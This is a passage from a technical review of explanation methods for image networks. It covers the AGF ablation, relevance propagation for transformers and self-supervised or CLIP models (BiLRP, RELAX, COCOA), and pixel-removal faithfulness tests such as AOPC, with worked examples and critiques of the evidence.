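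The shift helps explain why AGF's maps have clear boundaries. In the example, the gap between the highest and lowest scores grows from 5 to 10.9 in one layer, while the total stays at 2. Much of this growth comes from $A$, which largely repeats $C$. Overlapping filters in the next layer mix neighboring positions and narrow the gap again, so the growth over a whole network is hard to predict.

### The ablation

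Gur and colleagues ran an ablation on VGG-19, removing parts of their method one at a time to find out what each contributes. They used the same pixel-removal test, where a higher score is better.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 38.9 |
| No residual, only $C$ | 38.2 |
| Without $F_x$ | 37.5 |
| Without the sigmoid weighting | 37.5 |
| Without $M$ | 37.2 |
| Without $F_\nabla$ | 37.1 |
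| Grad-CAM as the residual | 37.1 |
| Without $A$ | 34.6 |

Dropping the entire residual lowers accuracy by 0.7 points, but dropping any single part of it lowers accuracy by at least 1.4 points. Dropping $A$ lowers it by 4.3 points. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, because the sampling error of an accuracy measured on 50,000 images is only about 0.2 points.

Most of the parts therefore make the map worse unless the others are present. There is a plausible reason why removing $A$ lowers the score. Gur and colleagues observe that the residual picks up more texture in layers closer to the pixels, and $A$ is the only part that ignores the activations in its own layer. It is also the only part that can be negative, so without it the layer gets a purely positive residual that is biased towards edges. This doesn't explain why removing $F_x$ or $M$, which should reduce that bias,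 also lowers the score.

Alternatively, the combination may have been tuned, in effect, to this test. If researchers try many combinations and keep the one with the highest score, every small change to it will appear to make it worse, whether or not each part has a sound purpose. The paper doesn't report how the formula for the residual was developed. An ablation on a different network would help show whether the parts really depend on one another.

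The version of AGF without a residual consists of little more than the modified softmax and the absolute-value rule, yet it scores 38.2 on this test, while z-plus scores 26.8. So 11.4 points of AGF's 12.1-point lead over z-plus remain without the factorisation. Nobody seems to have tested the softmax and the absolute-value rule separately, so either could be responsible for the gain.

All of these scores are for the class the network predicted, so they don't measure what the factorisation does for a second class, which was the main reason for adding it. Map $C$ alone should be vulnerable to convergence, so the residual may matter far more for a second class than 0.7 points suggest. The natural way to test this would have been an ablation on photos with two objects, explaining the less likely class.

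### A method without a derivation

AGF's strongest point is its ability to produce different maps for different classes in fine detail without a second pass for the competing classes, as the photos with two objects show. The user also doesn't have to set anything, whereas an LRP composite needs a rule for every type of layer and values for $\varepsilon$ or $\gamma$.

The method has no settings, but some of its choices are still arbitrary. Each part of the residual has a weight of 1, the sigmoid has a fixed slope, and the modified softmax has a fixed factor of ½. The scaling also makes the balance between the parts depend on the size of the relevance, because $M$ always peaks at 1, while $C$ and $A$ double when the relevance from above doubles.

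Gur and colleagues present their propagation rule as an instance of the theory in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*. For map $C$, we can find a root that fits. Unit A's inputs are (3, 1, 1, 1). Lowering those with positive weights by 60% and raising the one with a negative weight by 60% gives (1.2, 0.4, 1.6, 1), where A's sum is zero. Expanding around this root yields scores of (1.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0), exactly what $C$ passes down from A. This is weak support because the theory allows so many choices of root, and it doesn't extend to the factorisation, the residual or the shift, for which the evidence is the test results.

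AGF's clean object shapes may not show what the network relied on. Vukadin and colleagues warn that an outline of an object may not qualify as an attribution map, because it can leave out crucial evidence elsewhere in the image. AGF groups positions with similar channel values, which tends to fill in objects. If a network recognised a cat by one ear, the factorisation could spread the foreground over other positions that resemble it and so hide the network's reliance on the ear.

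### From AGF to transformers

The transformer method described earlier was presented in the same month as the AGF preprint, and the two papers share two authors. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) kept AGF's central idea of combining relevance with gradients, and AGF's tests for both the predicted and the true class.

They dropped nearly everything else, including the factorisation and the even subtraction. The starting relevance is 1 for the target class and 0 for all others, which avoids the problems of the modified softmax, including the reversal for negative logits. The paper mentions AGF once, in a list of earlier attribution methods, and doesn't include it among the baselines.

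In the ablation of the transformer method, no variant beat another that kept more of the method, whereas AGF's version without a residual did. On the same kind of test, the full transformer method scored 54.2. It scored 52.9 when the researchers replaced the gradients with the attention weights, 52.4 when they used only the layer nearest the output, and 37.4 when they used only the layer nearest the input. However, the researchers tried only three variants, and none removed the relevance.

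The new method's maps were also less detailed than AGF's. Vukadin and colleagues point out that a standard vision transformer divides an image into only 14 by 14 patches, which makes the maps as coarse as Grad-CAM's for VGG-16.

Chefer and colleagues openly acknowledge that their approach lacks theory. They call it "mechanistic" and say they aim for better results on the field's accepted benchmarks. They also acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether a map should cover the whole object or only the few places that determine the label. The AGF paper had explicitly adopted one of these two aims.

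Chefer (2021) continued this line of work in *Generic Attention Model Explainability for Interpreting Bi Modal and Encoder Decoder Transformers*, which covers models that process images and text together. The InterpretDL software library includes a version for models such as CLIP, which matches images with captions. This version uses gradients to compute attention maps and combines them in steps similar to attention rollout. By this stage, the main part of AGF that remained was the gradient for the chosen output.

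### AGF in 2025 and 2026

*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, singles out the paper on the transformer method as one of two that went beyond displaying attention weights and treated explaining transformers as a problem of relevance propagation.

Recent papers seem to have stopped comparing new methods with AGF. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP as Explanation*, tests a new gradient-based method for image classifiers against the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM. *Learn to Rank* (2026) still removes pixels in both orders, lowest-scoring first and highest-scoring first, but compares its method with Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and several newer methods for transformers. The older, simpler baselines are still used, although AGF beat integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM in its own paper.

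The shift to transformers probably explains much of this, since AGF's factorisation was designed for the feature maps of convolutional networks. The repository, *Official code for "Visualization of Supervised and Self-Supervised Neural Networks"*, also requires old versions of Python (3.6) and PyTorch (1.1), so anyone adding AGF to a new comparison may first have to update the code.

The abbreviation AGF is also used for a different method. In *Generalized Attention Flow* (2025), it refers to one of several methods that explain transformers by treating attention as a network of pipes and calculating the maximum flow through it. The paper's strong results for AGF on text do not apply to attribution-guided factorisation.

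## Explaining networks trained without labels

Relevance propagation has to start from a single number. A classifier provides one logit per class, but a self-supervised network usually outputs a representation, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that other programs use as input. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, point out that the user doesn't know what the individual numbers mean, so there is no obvious one to explain. They also tried networks designed so that each number represents one property of the image, such as a shape's size or position. The maps for single numbers were still hard to interpret, and several numbers often depended on the same part of the image.

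Researchers therefore have to derive a single number from the network, and their choice determines what the map explains.

| Starting point | Question the map answers |
|---|---|
| The network's own training task | Which pixels led to its answer in that task? |
| A linear classifier trained on the representation | Which pixels let that classifier recognise the class? |
| The similarity of two images | Which parts of the images match? |
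| The representation itself | Which pixels shaped it most? |
| The similarity to a reference set | Which pixels make the image resemble the set? |
| The similarity to a caption | Which pixels fit the text? |

### The network's own training task

Gur and colleagues applied AGF to two ResNet-50 networks, one trained with SeLa and one with SCAN. Both methods sort images into clusters and train the network to predict an image's cluster, so the last layer has a logit for each cluster. The obvious starting point is the highest logit, but Gur and colleagues first compare the image with a similar one:

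1. Compute the activations just below the last layer (the features) for the image and for a set of other images.
2. Find the nearest neighbour, the image with the closest features.
3. Subtract the neighbour's features from the image's features.
4. Apply the last layer to the difference.
5. Choose the cluster with the highest score and run AGF for it, with the logits from the difference and the activations from the image itself.

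The subtraction is meant to emphasise what is unique to the image. The paper's main text describes subtracting logits, but its pseudocode subtracts features. If the last layer is linear, the two results differ only by the biases, which cancel when the logits are subtracted.

The subtraction can change which cluster the map explains. Suppose an image has a fur feature of 4 and a collar feature of 2, and its neighbour has 4 and 0. If cluster A's logit equals the fur feature and cluster B's equals the collar feature, the network puts the image in cluster A. Subtracting the neighbour's features leaves 0 and 2, so the procedure explains cluster B. This seems a particular problem for SCAN, which trains the network to assign an image and its nearest neighbours to the same cluster, because subtracting a neighbour may remove the features that determined the cluster.

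Gur and colleagues compared subtracting the neighbour with adding it or leaving it out. They scored the maps with their pixel-removal test, where a higher score is better, and also included a supervised network.

| Network and method | Neighbour subtracted | Neighbour added | No neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeLa, AGF | 37.8 | 37.4 | 36.9 |
| SeLa, RAP | 37.2 | 36.3 | 34.5 |
| SCAN, AGF | 38.1 | 37.9 | 37.0 |
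| SCAN, RAP | 37.4 | 36.8 | 34.8 |
| Supervised, AGF | 42.4 | 42.1 | 41.2 |
| Supervised, RAP | 41.6 | 41.2 | 40.0 |

Subtracting the neighbour works best in every row, but adding it achieves 56% to 82% of the same gain. Subtraction is meant to emphasise what is unique to an image. Adding a similar image does the opposite by strengthening what the two share, so the stated reason for subtracting can explain only a small part of the improvement. The procedure also helps the supervised network, so the gain has little to do with missing labels. The paper doesn't report a control with a randomly chosen image, which would have shown whether the neighbour has to be similar.

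Subtracting the neighbour narrows AGF's lead over RAP on the self-supervised networks. The lead falls to 0.6 or 0.7 points, from 2.4 for SeLa and 2.2 for SCAN.

### Do such networks learn to segment images?

Gur and colleagues also compared maps from self-supervised networks with outlines that people had drawn around objects. AGF matched the outlines better than the other attribution methods, except that its pixel accuracy was slightly lower on RotNet (described below). They conclude that self-supervised networks implicitly learn semantic segmentation, meaning which pixels belong to which kind of object.

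The experiment doesn't separate what the network learned from what AGF adds. AGF's factorisation tends to fill in whole objects, so some of the agreement with the outlines may come from AGF itself. Running AGF on untrained copies of the same networks would help to measure how much.

A better design keeps the map-making method fixed and changes the training. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) describes such a comparison for DINO, which trains a network to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself on different crops of an image. The comparison used Jaccard similarity, the area where two regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. Thresholded attention maps from a DINO transformer had a Jaccard similarity of 45.9% with the true outlines, compared with 27.3% for a transformer trained with labels.

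This is good evidence that training without labels can help a network separate objects from their background. But attention maps show where the network gathers information, not how much each pixel contributed to an output. The review also reports that this property did not appear in convolutional networks, the only kind that Gur and colleagues tested. The DINO result therefore doesn't support their broader claim.

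### A linear classifier on top

RotNet learns to predict how far an image has been rotated. A map for its own output would show which pixels reveal the rotation, such as a strip of sky at the side of the picture. To get maps for object classes, Gur and colleagues used ImageNet labels to train a linear classifier on the features of each layer of a RotNet-trained AlexNet, then ran AGF from the classifier's logits.

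The maps matched object outlines better at deeper layers. In the published example, the early layers produced edge-like patterns and the deeper ones produced more complex shapes. Similarly, linear classifiers classify images more accurately from RotNet's deeper layers.

However, the classifier reintroduces human labels. Although the network learned its features without labels, labeled images determined which combination of features counts as "dog". The map can show that the features contain enough information to find dogs, but not that the network represented dogs as a category before the classifier was added.

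### The similarity of two images

Many uses of a representation depend only on comparisons. An image search, for example, returns the pictures whose representations are closest to that of the query. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, explain the dot product of two representations, which multiplies them number by number and adds the results:

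$$y(x, x') = \sum_k \phi_k(x)\,\phi_k(x')$$

Here $\phi_k$ is the $k$-th number in the representation. The BiLRP method scores every pair of input features, one from each image, because a match involves a part of each image.

For example, suppose a linear network with two input features computes the representation $\phi_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $\phi_2 = x_2$. The inputs (2, 1) and (1, 3) then have representations (3, 1) and (4, 3), and their similarity is the dot product 3 × 4 + 1 × 3 = 15.

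BiLRP runs LRP separately for each number in each representation. For $\phi_1$, the inputs receive relevances of (2, 1) in the first example and (1, 3) in the second. For $\phi_2$, they receive (0, 1) and (0, 3). Multiplying every score from the first example by every score from the second, and adding the results for $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$, gives the pairwise scores:

| | Second example, $x'_1 = 1$ | Second example, $x'_2 = 3$ | Sum |
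|---|---|---|---|
| First example, $x_1 = 2$ | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| First example, $x_2 = 1$ | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Sum | 3 | 12 | 15 |

The scores add up to the similarity, and Eberle and colleagues prove that this also holds for deep ReLU networks without biases. In general, the method computes

$$R_{ii'} = \sum_k R_i^{(k)}(x)\; R_{i'}^{(k)}(x')$$

where $R_i^{(k)}(x)$ is the relevance that input $i$ receives when LRP explains $\phi_k(x)$.

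The row sums, 8 and 7, are an ordinary attribution map for the first example. LRP can compute that map in one backward pass by starting $\phi_1$ with a relevance of 12 and $\phi_2$ with 3. This takes much less computation, but the map doesn't show which part of the second image each part of the first one matched.

Computing pairwise scores takes a backward pass for every number in each representation. Eberle and colleagues used the last convolutional features of VGG-16. For their 128-by-128-pixel images, these contain 8,192 numbers, so a pair of images would need 16,384 passes. They first projected the features onto 100 random directions, which reduced the number of passes to 200. They also pooled the pixels into blocks. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) did the same when it used BiLRP to look for shortcuts in unsupervised models.

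To test BiLRP against a known answer, Eberle and colleagues trained a small network to count the matches between two sequences of six digits. A good explanation should link only the matching digits. With the LRP-0 rule, BiLRP found the matches but also produced spurious negative scores. The gamma rule with $\gamma = 0.09$ greatly reduced these scores and came closer to the true pattern. Both versions beat two simpler baselines.

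The test assumes implementation invariance, which the gamma rule lacks. The network could in principle count matches differently from the hand-written program, and an accurate account of its calculations would then score lower. Still, a user who wants to know why two sequences are similar will reasonably expect the matching digits to stand out.

On photographs, BiLRP matched the eyes of two birds and the front parts of two planes. It traced the similarity between a horse and a sheep to the horse's muzzle and the sheep's head. The network in these examples, VGG-16, was trained with labels, but BiLRP needs only the network's features and works the same way for a self-supervised network.

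Eberle and colleagues also used the maps to make a testable prediction. For pairs of faces, the similarity at VGG-16's last convolutional stage depended mostly on the eyes or nose, while at an intermediate stage it depended on more of the face. This suggested that the last stage had lost details needed to tell people apart. Linear classifiers trained to identify 605 people confirmed this, reaching 62% accuracy with features from the intermediate stage and 19% with features from the last.

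### The representation itself

With only one image, a natural choice is to compare its representation with itself. Crabbé and van der Schaar define the function

$$g_x(\tilde{x}) = \sum_k f_k(x)\, f_k(\tilde{x})$$

where $f_k(x)$ is the $k$-th number in the image's representation. The image $x$ stays fixed, and an ordinary attribution method explains how the output of $g_x$ depends on $\tilde{x}$, starting at $\tilde{x} = x$. This amounts to making a map for every number in the representation and weighting each map by that number. For LRP, a representation of (3, 1, 0) would give starting relevances of 9, 1 and 0, so the most active units dominate the map.

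If the attribution method satisfies completeness, the scores add up to the squared length of the representation, minus a constant for the reference input. *Rectified LpJEPA* (2026) computes its Grad-CAM-style maps directly from the squared length. The gradient of the squared length at the image is twice that of $g_x$, so both give the same map after scaling. In a photo of a cat and a laptop, much of one network version's attribution fell on the background, and that version tended to retrieve pictures of laptops. This agreement is encouraging, but it comes from a single photo.

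Crabbé and van der Schaar tested their method by masking the highest-scoring inputs and measuring how far the representation moved. They used an autoencoder for handwritten digits, another for heart recordings, and a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR. SimCLR trains a network to produce similar representations for two altered copies of the same image and dissimilar ones for different images. In all three networks, masking by score moved the representation much further than masking at random, and integrated gradients worked best.

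They then compared encoders trained on the digits for different tasks. The maps of encoders trained to reconstruct, denoise or fill in images correlated with one another at 0.31 to 0.39. A classifier's maps correlated with theirs at 0.32 to 0.44, so training with labels changed the maps no more than switching between unsupervised tasks did. But the published table leaves out the correlation between two encoders trained on the same task. If that correlation is also about 0.4, the differences may come mostly from the random starting weights.

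### RELAX

Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021), in *RELAX*, had taken a different approach that needs no access to the network's layers. RELAX covers random parts of the image and compares the representation of each masked copy with the original. A pixel's score is

$$R_p = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} s_n M_p^{(n)}$$

where $M_p^{(n)}$ is 1 if mask $n$ leaves pixel $p$ visible, 0 if it hides the pixel and in between at soft edges, and $s_n$ is the cosine similarity between the two representations.

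Suppose an image consists of a dog and a lawn, and the representation depends only on the dog. The similarity is 1 when the dog is visible and 0 otherwise. Averaged over the four possible masks, the dog scores 0.5 and the lawn 0.25. The lawn gets a positive score only because one mask shows it together with the dog, so RELAX violates the dummy axiom. Its scores are useful for ranking pixels but not for measuring each pixel's share of the representation.

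The cosine similarity of an image with itself is 1, the highest possible value, so its gradient at that point is zero and a plain gradient map would be blank. RELAX avoids this problem by comparing the image with heavily masked copies.

Wickstrøm and colleagues used 3,000 masks per image and write that this keeps the error of a score below 0.01 with 99% probability. But their formula requires about 26,500 masks for that guarantee. With 3,000 masks, it only guarantees an error below 0.03 with the same probability. The actual error may be smaller, since such bounds are cautious.

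The table compares ResNet-50 encoders trained with labels, with SimCLR or with SwAV, which matches different views of an image to a shared set of prototypes. For each encoder, it gives the percentage of PASCAL VOC images in which the highest-scoring pixel lay on any object.

| Method | Supervised | SimCLR | SwAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gradient | 67.1 | 59.9 | 60.0 |
| SmoothGrad version | 62.8 | 60.1 | 59.8 |
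| RELAX | 72.6 | 68.7 | 67.8 |

The baselines are rather weak because they average the gradients of all the numbers in the representation without weighting them, so gradients of opposite sign cancel. The differences between the columns also matter for the claim about segmentation, because with the same method and architecture, the supervised network's maps found objects more often than those of the self-supervised networks, which is the reverse of the DINO result.

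RELAX also beat the gradient baselines on a faithfulness measure, but the measure used AlexNet as the classifier instead of the encoders being explained, so the result shows at most that the highlighted pixels matter to some image classifier. In a user study, 13 people each chose their preferred map for 10 images. RELAX received 79 of the 130 votes, and a version that removes uncertain pixels received 29. The participants' comments suggest that they liked maps focused on objects, which do not necessarily reflect what the network uses.

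In that version, a pixel is uncertain if the similarity varies a lot between masks. *REPEAT* argues that this measures the spread of the importance scores, not how certain it is that the pixel is important.

### Comparison with a reference set

A map of the representation can't answer why an image of a dog resembles images of cats. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, let the user choose a set of reference images, called the corpus, and a contrasting set, called the foil. Their method, COCOA, explains the image's average cosine similarity to the corpus minus its average similarity to the foil:

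$$\gamma(x) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} s(x, c) - \frac{1}{|F|} \sum_{v \in F} s(x, v)$$

For example, suppose a photo of a dog on a lawn has a similarity of 0.8 to a corpus of dogs and 0.5 to a foil of random images, a difference of 0.3. Covering the lawn lowers both similarities by 0.2, so the difference stays at 0.3 and the lawn's attribution is zero. Covering the muzzle lowers only the similarity to dogs, to 0.6, so the difference falls to 0.1.

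Lin and colleagues tested the maps with a classifier trained on the representations. In the insertion test, they added pixels to a blurred copy of the image, highest-scoring first, and measured the classifier's probability for the corpus's class, so a higher probability is better. In the deletion test, they blurred the highest-scoring pixels first, so a lower probability is better. The table shows results with random masks for SimCLR on ImageNet, where the image belonged to the corpus's class, and for SimSiam, another self-supervised method, on CIFAR-10, where it belonged to a different class.

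| Starting point | Same class, insertion | Same class, deletion | Other class, insertion | Other class, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RELAX | 0.396 | 0.160 | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| Own representation minus foil | 0.424 | 0.141 | 0.040 | 0.081 |
| Corpus only | 0.394 | 0.166 | 0.086 | 0.043 |
| COCOA | 0.456 | 0.126 | 0.107 | 0.031 |
| Random order | 0.269 | 0.268 | 0.070 | 0.070 |

When the image belonged to another class, RELAX did worse than a random order, which makes sense because the pixels that make a picture of a dog most like itself also make it less like a cat. COCOA had the best scores in nearly all the experiments. One exception was integrated gradients on CIFAR-10, where the image's own representation was a slightly better starting point for insertion when the image belonged to the corpus's class (0.403 compared with 0.386).

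Someone has to collect the corpus examples, so COCOA still depends on human categories, though it needs far fewer labels than a linear classifier. The experiments used 100 corpus images per class, and results were similar with 20 or more. A map can also be misleading if the network never learned anything about the corpus, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that COCOA can't detect this.

### DINO and current vision transformers

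Recent work on self-supervised transformers combines these starting points with the newer LRP rules. *HiLRP* (2026) starts from the cosine similarity between the representations of an image and its mirror image, and propagates it back to the original image's pixels. The resulting map shows which pixels support the network's invariance to flipping, a property that many self-supervised methods train for directly.

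The cosine ignores the length of a representation, so it causes the same loss of relevance as layer normalisation. *HiLRP* uses a similar remedy, treating the lengths of the representations as constants.

*What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) applies AttnLRP to DINOv3, a recent successor to DINO, to examine how it distinguishes individual animals. The study treats queries and keys as constants and sends no relevance through the softmax, because this conserved relevance much better on DINOv3. It also measures pixels against the image's mean color instead of black, so that a black stripe can receive relevance.

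The method produces a separate map of the test image for each relevant training image, starting from that training image's features. If two training images have features pointing in almost the same direction, their maps are almost the same. This similarity is justified because the maps have similar starting points, unlike the maps for different classes that converge under z-plus.

*DINO-QPM* (2026) summarises a finding by Darcet and colleagues that DINOv2 and other large vision transformers use some patches in uninformative areas to store information about the whole image. These patches stand out in attention maps even though they show little. Adding register tokens, which belong to no patch, gives the network somewhere else to store this information. Without them, an attribution map that stops at the patches could highlight an empty piece of sky because of what the network stored there.

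### Images and captions

CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder on captioned photographs, so that a photograph and its caption get similar representations. It learns from descriptions people wrote, but it has no fixed list of classes. Relevance propagation can start from the similarity between a photograph and a caption instead of from a class logit.

Lin and colleagues used captions as the corpus and foil for COCOA. With "This is a photo of a bee" as the corpus and the same sentence about a flower as the foil, the map highlighted the bee; when the captions were swapped, it highlighted the flower. Maps of the image's own representation were mostly spread over several objects. These examples were hand-picked and were not scored.

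*Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that CLIP's attention maps are too sparse to be good explanations. Its method uses gradients of the similarity between image and caption to weight the channels and positions of the token features, and it can score both caption words and image regions. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) instead groups patches into clusters, weakens the attention to one cluster at a time and records how far the similarity drops. If it falls from 0.30 to 0.18, the cluster's importance is 0.12. This measures an actual change in the network's output, but it can't distinguish between patches within a cluster.

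Such maps don't show which word matched which region. For the caption "a dog beside a red car", a map could highlight the dog and the car even if the network had linked "red" to the dog's collar. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) therefore uses integrated Jacobians, which score every pair of a word token and an image patch. The paper overstates the limits of integrated gradients when it claims that they can't be applied to models with two encoders. With a fixed caption, the similarity is an ordinary function of the image, so integrated gradients can explain it. However, like the row sums in the BiLRP example, the result doesn't include scores for individual pairs.

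According to the survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), Integrated Jacobians and BiLRP both compute a table for each encoder that links its inputs to the numbers in its representation, then multiply the two tables. Integrated Jacobians get the tables by averaging gradients along a path from a reference input, while BiLRP uses propagation rules. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) also scores interactions between words and image patches, and cites user studies in which people needed pairwise scores to understand complex models of images and text.

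Which images a network treats as similar depends on how it was trained. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) searched a large collection for pairs of images that CLIP rated above 0.8 in similarity and DINO below 0.5, or the reverse. CLIP tended to group images by the type of object or by visible text, while DINO responded more to color schemes. A similarity map for DINO that highlights a patch of matching color may therefore be accurate, even if the user expected it to highlight the object.

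## Testing a map by removing pixels

Many of the scores in earlier sections come from perturbation tests. If a map is faithful, removing its highest-scoring pixels should lower the network's output quickly, and removing its lowest-scoring pixels should hardly lower it. The tester doesn't need to know where the object is or which pixels ought to matter, but the result depends heavily on the removal method.

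### The procedure

Bach and colleagues had tested LRP by flipping black and white pixels. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to color photographs. Later papers usually cite the 2017 journal version. The procedure involves five choices:

| Choice | 2015 test | Common alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Most relevant first | Least relevant first |
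| Size of each piece | Squares of 9 by 9 pixels | Single pixels, larger patches |
| Replacement | Random colors | Black, average color, blur, filling in from the surroundings |
| Recorded output | Score of the predicted class | Probability, accuracy over many images |
| Summary | Area over the curve | Area under the curve, area between the curves for both orders |

The choice of which output to measure can hide the effect of removing pixels. Suppose removing a patch lowers the dog logit from 10 to 6 while the cat logit stays at 5. Accuracy stays the same because the network still answers "dog".

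The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average drop in the output:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right)$$

Here $x^{(0)}$ is the original image, $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals, and $L$ is the number of removals. The result is averaged over many images. Higher values are better when the most relevant pixels are removed first, and lower values are better when the least relevant are removed first. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) uses the area under the curve instead, which reverses these directions but gives the same ranking.

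For example, suppose four patches add 6, 3, 1 and 0 to a class score of 10, and a map ranks them correctly.

| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Least relevant first | 10 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Random order, on average | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 5 |

In an additive model like this one, the areas for the two orders sum to 10 for every map, because a patch removed early in one order is removed late in the other. Both orders therefore rank maps identically. If the rankings differ on a real network, the patches must interact, either in the original image or because of what replaced them.

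The test uses only the order of the scores. A map with scores of 9.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 would get the same result as the correct map, although it badly overstates the first patch. Ancona and colleagues' sensitivity-n test addresses this by removing a fixed number of inputs and comparing the drop in the output with the sum of the removed inputs' scores.

### When either of two patches is enough

Suppose an image is divided into four patches, and a dog's ears fill two of them, one ear in each. A network gives "dog" a score of 10 if it sees at least one ear and 0 otherwise. A map that credits both ears equally is correct, but removing one ear doesn't change the score. If the test stops after that removal, the correct map gets an AOPC of zero. If the test removes all four patches, starting with the ears, the scores are 10, 10, 0, 0 and 0, and the AOPC is 6.

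Another map gives all the credit to the left ear and zero to the other three patches. Its AOPC is 6, 4 or 2, depending on whether the software happens to remove the right ear second, third or last. Removing the least relevant patches first gives both maps scores of 10, 10, 10, 10 and 0, the best possible result, so this version of the test can't detect that one map left out an ear.

The map may still be correct. If a max-pooling unit passed on only the left ear's activation, the map accurately describes how the network processed the original image. The perturbation test measures how the network responds to altered images, in which the unit can pass on the right ear's activation instead.

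### Early results for LRP

Samek and colleagues tested 5,040 images from each of three collections. They replaced the 100 highest-ranked squares, which cover 15.7% of an image, with random colors and repeated this ten times. LRP had the largest AOPC on all three collections, followed by deconvolution (a relative of guided backpropagation) and then the size of the gradient. The epsilon rule did slightly better than alpha-beta with $\alpha = 2$. On SUN397, a collection of scenes, the gradient did worse than a random order.

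The group included several of LRP's developers, but they kept the settings from the original LRP paper instead of tuning them for the test. The test removed only the top-ranked 16% of each image, so the results apply only to that part of each map.

They also compared four kinds of replacement on SUN397. The class score fell much faster with two kinds of random color than with blur or the average color. They took this to mean that random colors remove information more effectively, but squares of colored noise could also lower the score by disrupting the classification.

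### The tests of RAP and AGF

Nam and colleagues tested RAP on 10,000 ImageNet validation images that the network had classified correctly. They set pixels to zero 100 at a time, starting with the least relevant, up to 4,000 pixels, and measured the accuracy of VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Accuracy hardly changed with RAP but fell quickly with the other methods that produce negative scores. The paper gives these results only as curves.

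At the usual image size of 224 by 224 pixels, 4,000 pixels are 8% of the image. A map can therefore do well if it reliably identifies a small area that doesn't matter, regardless of how it ranks the rest.

The test also favors RAP because its lowest scores mostly lie in the background. With alpha-beta or gradient times input, the lowest scores are often scattered over the object, so zeroing those pixels removes parts of it. A fairer comparison would also rank the other methods' pixels by the absolute value of their scores.

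Gur and colleagues also removed the least relevant pixels first when they tested AGF on VGG-19, but they used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The table adds three methods to the scores given earlier, including FullGrad, which combines gradient maps from all layers of the network. Higher scores are better.

| Method | Predicted class | True class |
|---|---|---|
| AGF | 38.9 | 40.0 |
| RAP | 38.7 | 38.7 |
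| Grad-CAM | 37.8 | 39.4 |
| FullGrad | 32.1 | 32.4 |
| LRP, z-plus | 26.8 | 26.8 |
| LRP, alpha-beta | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 12.0 | 12.1 |

AGF's lead is only 0.2 points over RAP for the predicted class and 0.6 points over Grad-CAM for the true class. The paper gives no uncertainty for these figures. The 0.2-point lead over RAP is about as large as the sampling error of a single accuracy. The error of the difference between two methods is probably smaller, because both used the same images, but calculating it would require per-image results. The experiment also used only one trained network. The 0.2-point lead over RAP is therefore too small to matter much, but AGF's 12-point lead over z-plus is clearly real on this test.

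The improvement for the true class plausibly comes from correcting images that the network first misclassifies. Suppose a photo labeled "cat" shows both a cat and a dog, and the network classifies it as "dog". A class-specific map for "cat" gives the dog's pixels low relevance, so the test removes them early, and the network may then switch to the correct class. A map that is the same for both classes can't produce this gain.

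### What a map of the image centre would score

Removing the least relevant pixels first mainly tests whether a map can identify unimportant regions, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. A map that covers the whole object can do this without showing which part of the object the network used.

Photographers tend to put the main object near the middle, so even a map that scores pixels by their closeness to the centre could do well. Suppose an image consists of 4 by 4 patches, a dog fills the middle four, and the network answers correctly as long as the patch showing the dog's head is visible. The table shows the average share of steps at which the answer is correct, counting the unaltered image as one step.

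| Map | Least relevant first, all 16 patches | Least relevant first, 4 patches | Most relevant first, 4 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head, then the rest of the dog | 94% | 100% | 20% |
| Centre of the image | 85% | 100% | 50% |
| Random order | 50% | 88% | 88% |

The centre map uses neither the network nor the image, yet it achieves four fifths of the possible improvement over a random order when the test removes all 16 patches. If the test stops after four patches, the centre map ties with the best map. Only the test that removes the most relevant patches first and stops early clearly separates the two maps, because its score depends on the order of the patches within the dog. A map of the dog's outline would get the same scores as the centre map.

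RAP's test stops early and removes the least relevant pixels first, so it resembles the middle column. AGF's test continues much further, but Gur and colleagues report that AGF's lead was largest with 40% to 80% of the pixels removed. At that stage, a method may score well largely because it has kept the object. The test therefore suits a method that aims to find the pixels belonging to a class, but it provides weak evidence about which of those pixels the network relied on.

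The results for AGF include neither a centre map nor a random order, though a centre map would have been an easy control to add. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* recommends a random order as the lower baseline and a brute-force search for the order that gives the best score as the upper one.

### Images unlike the training data

A photo with gray holes or squares of colored noise looks unlike anything in the training data. The output may therefore drop because the image is strange rather than because important pixels are gone.

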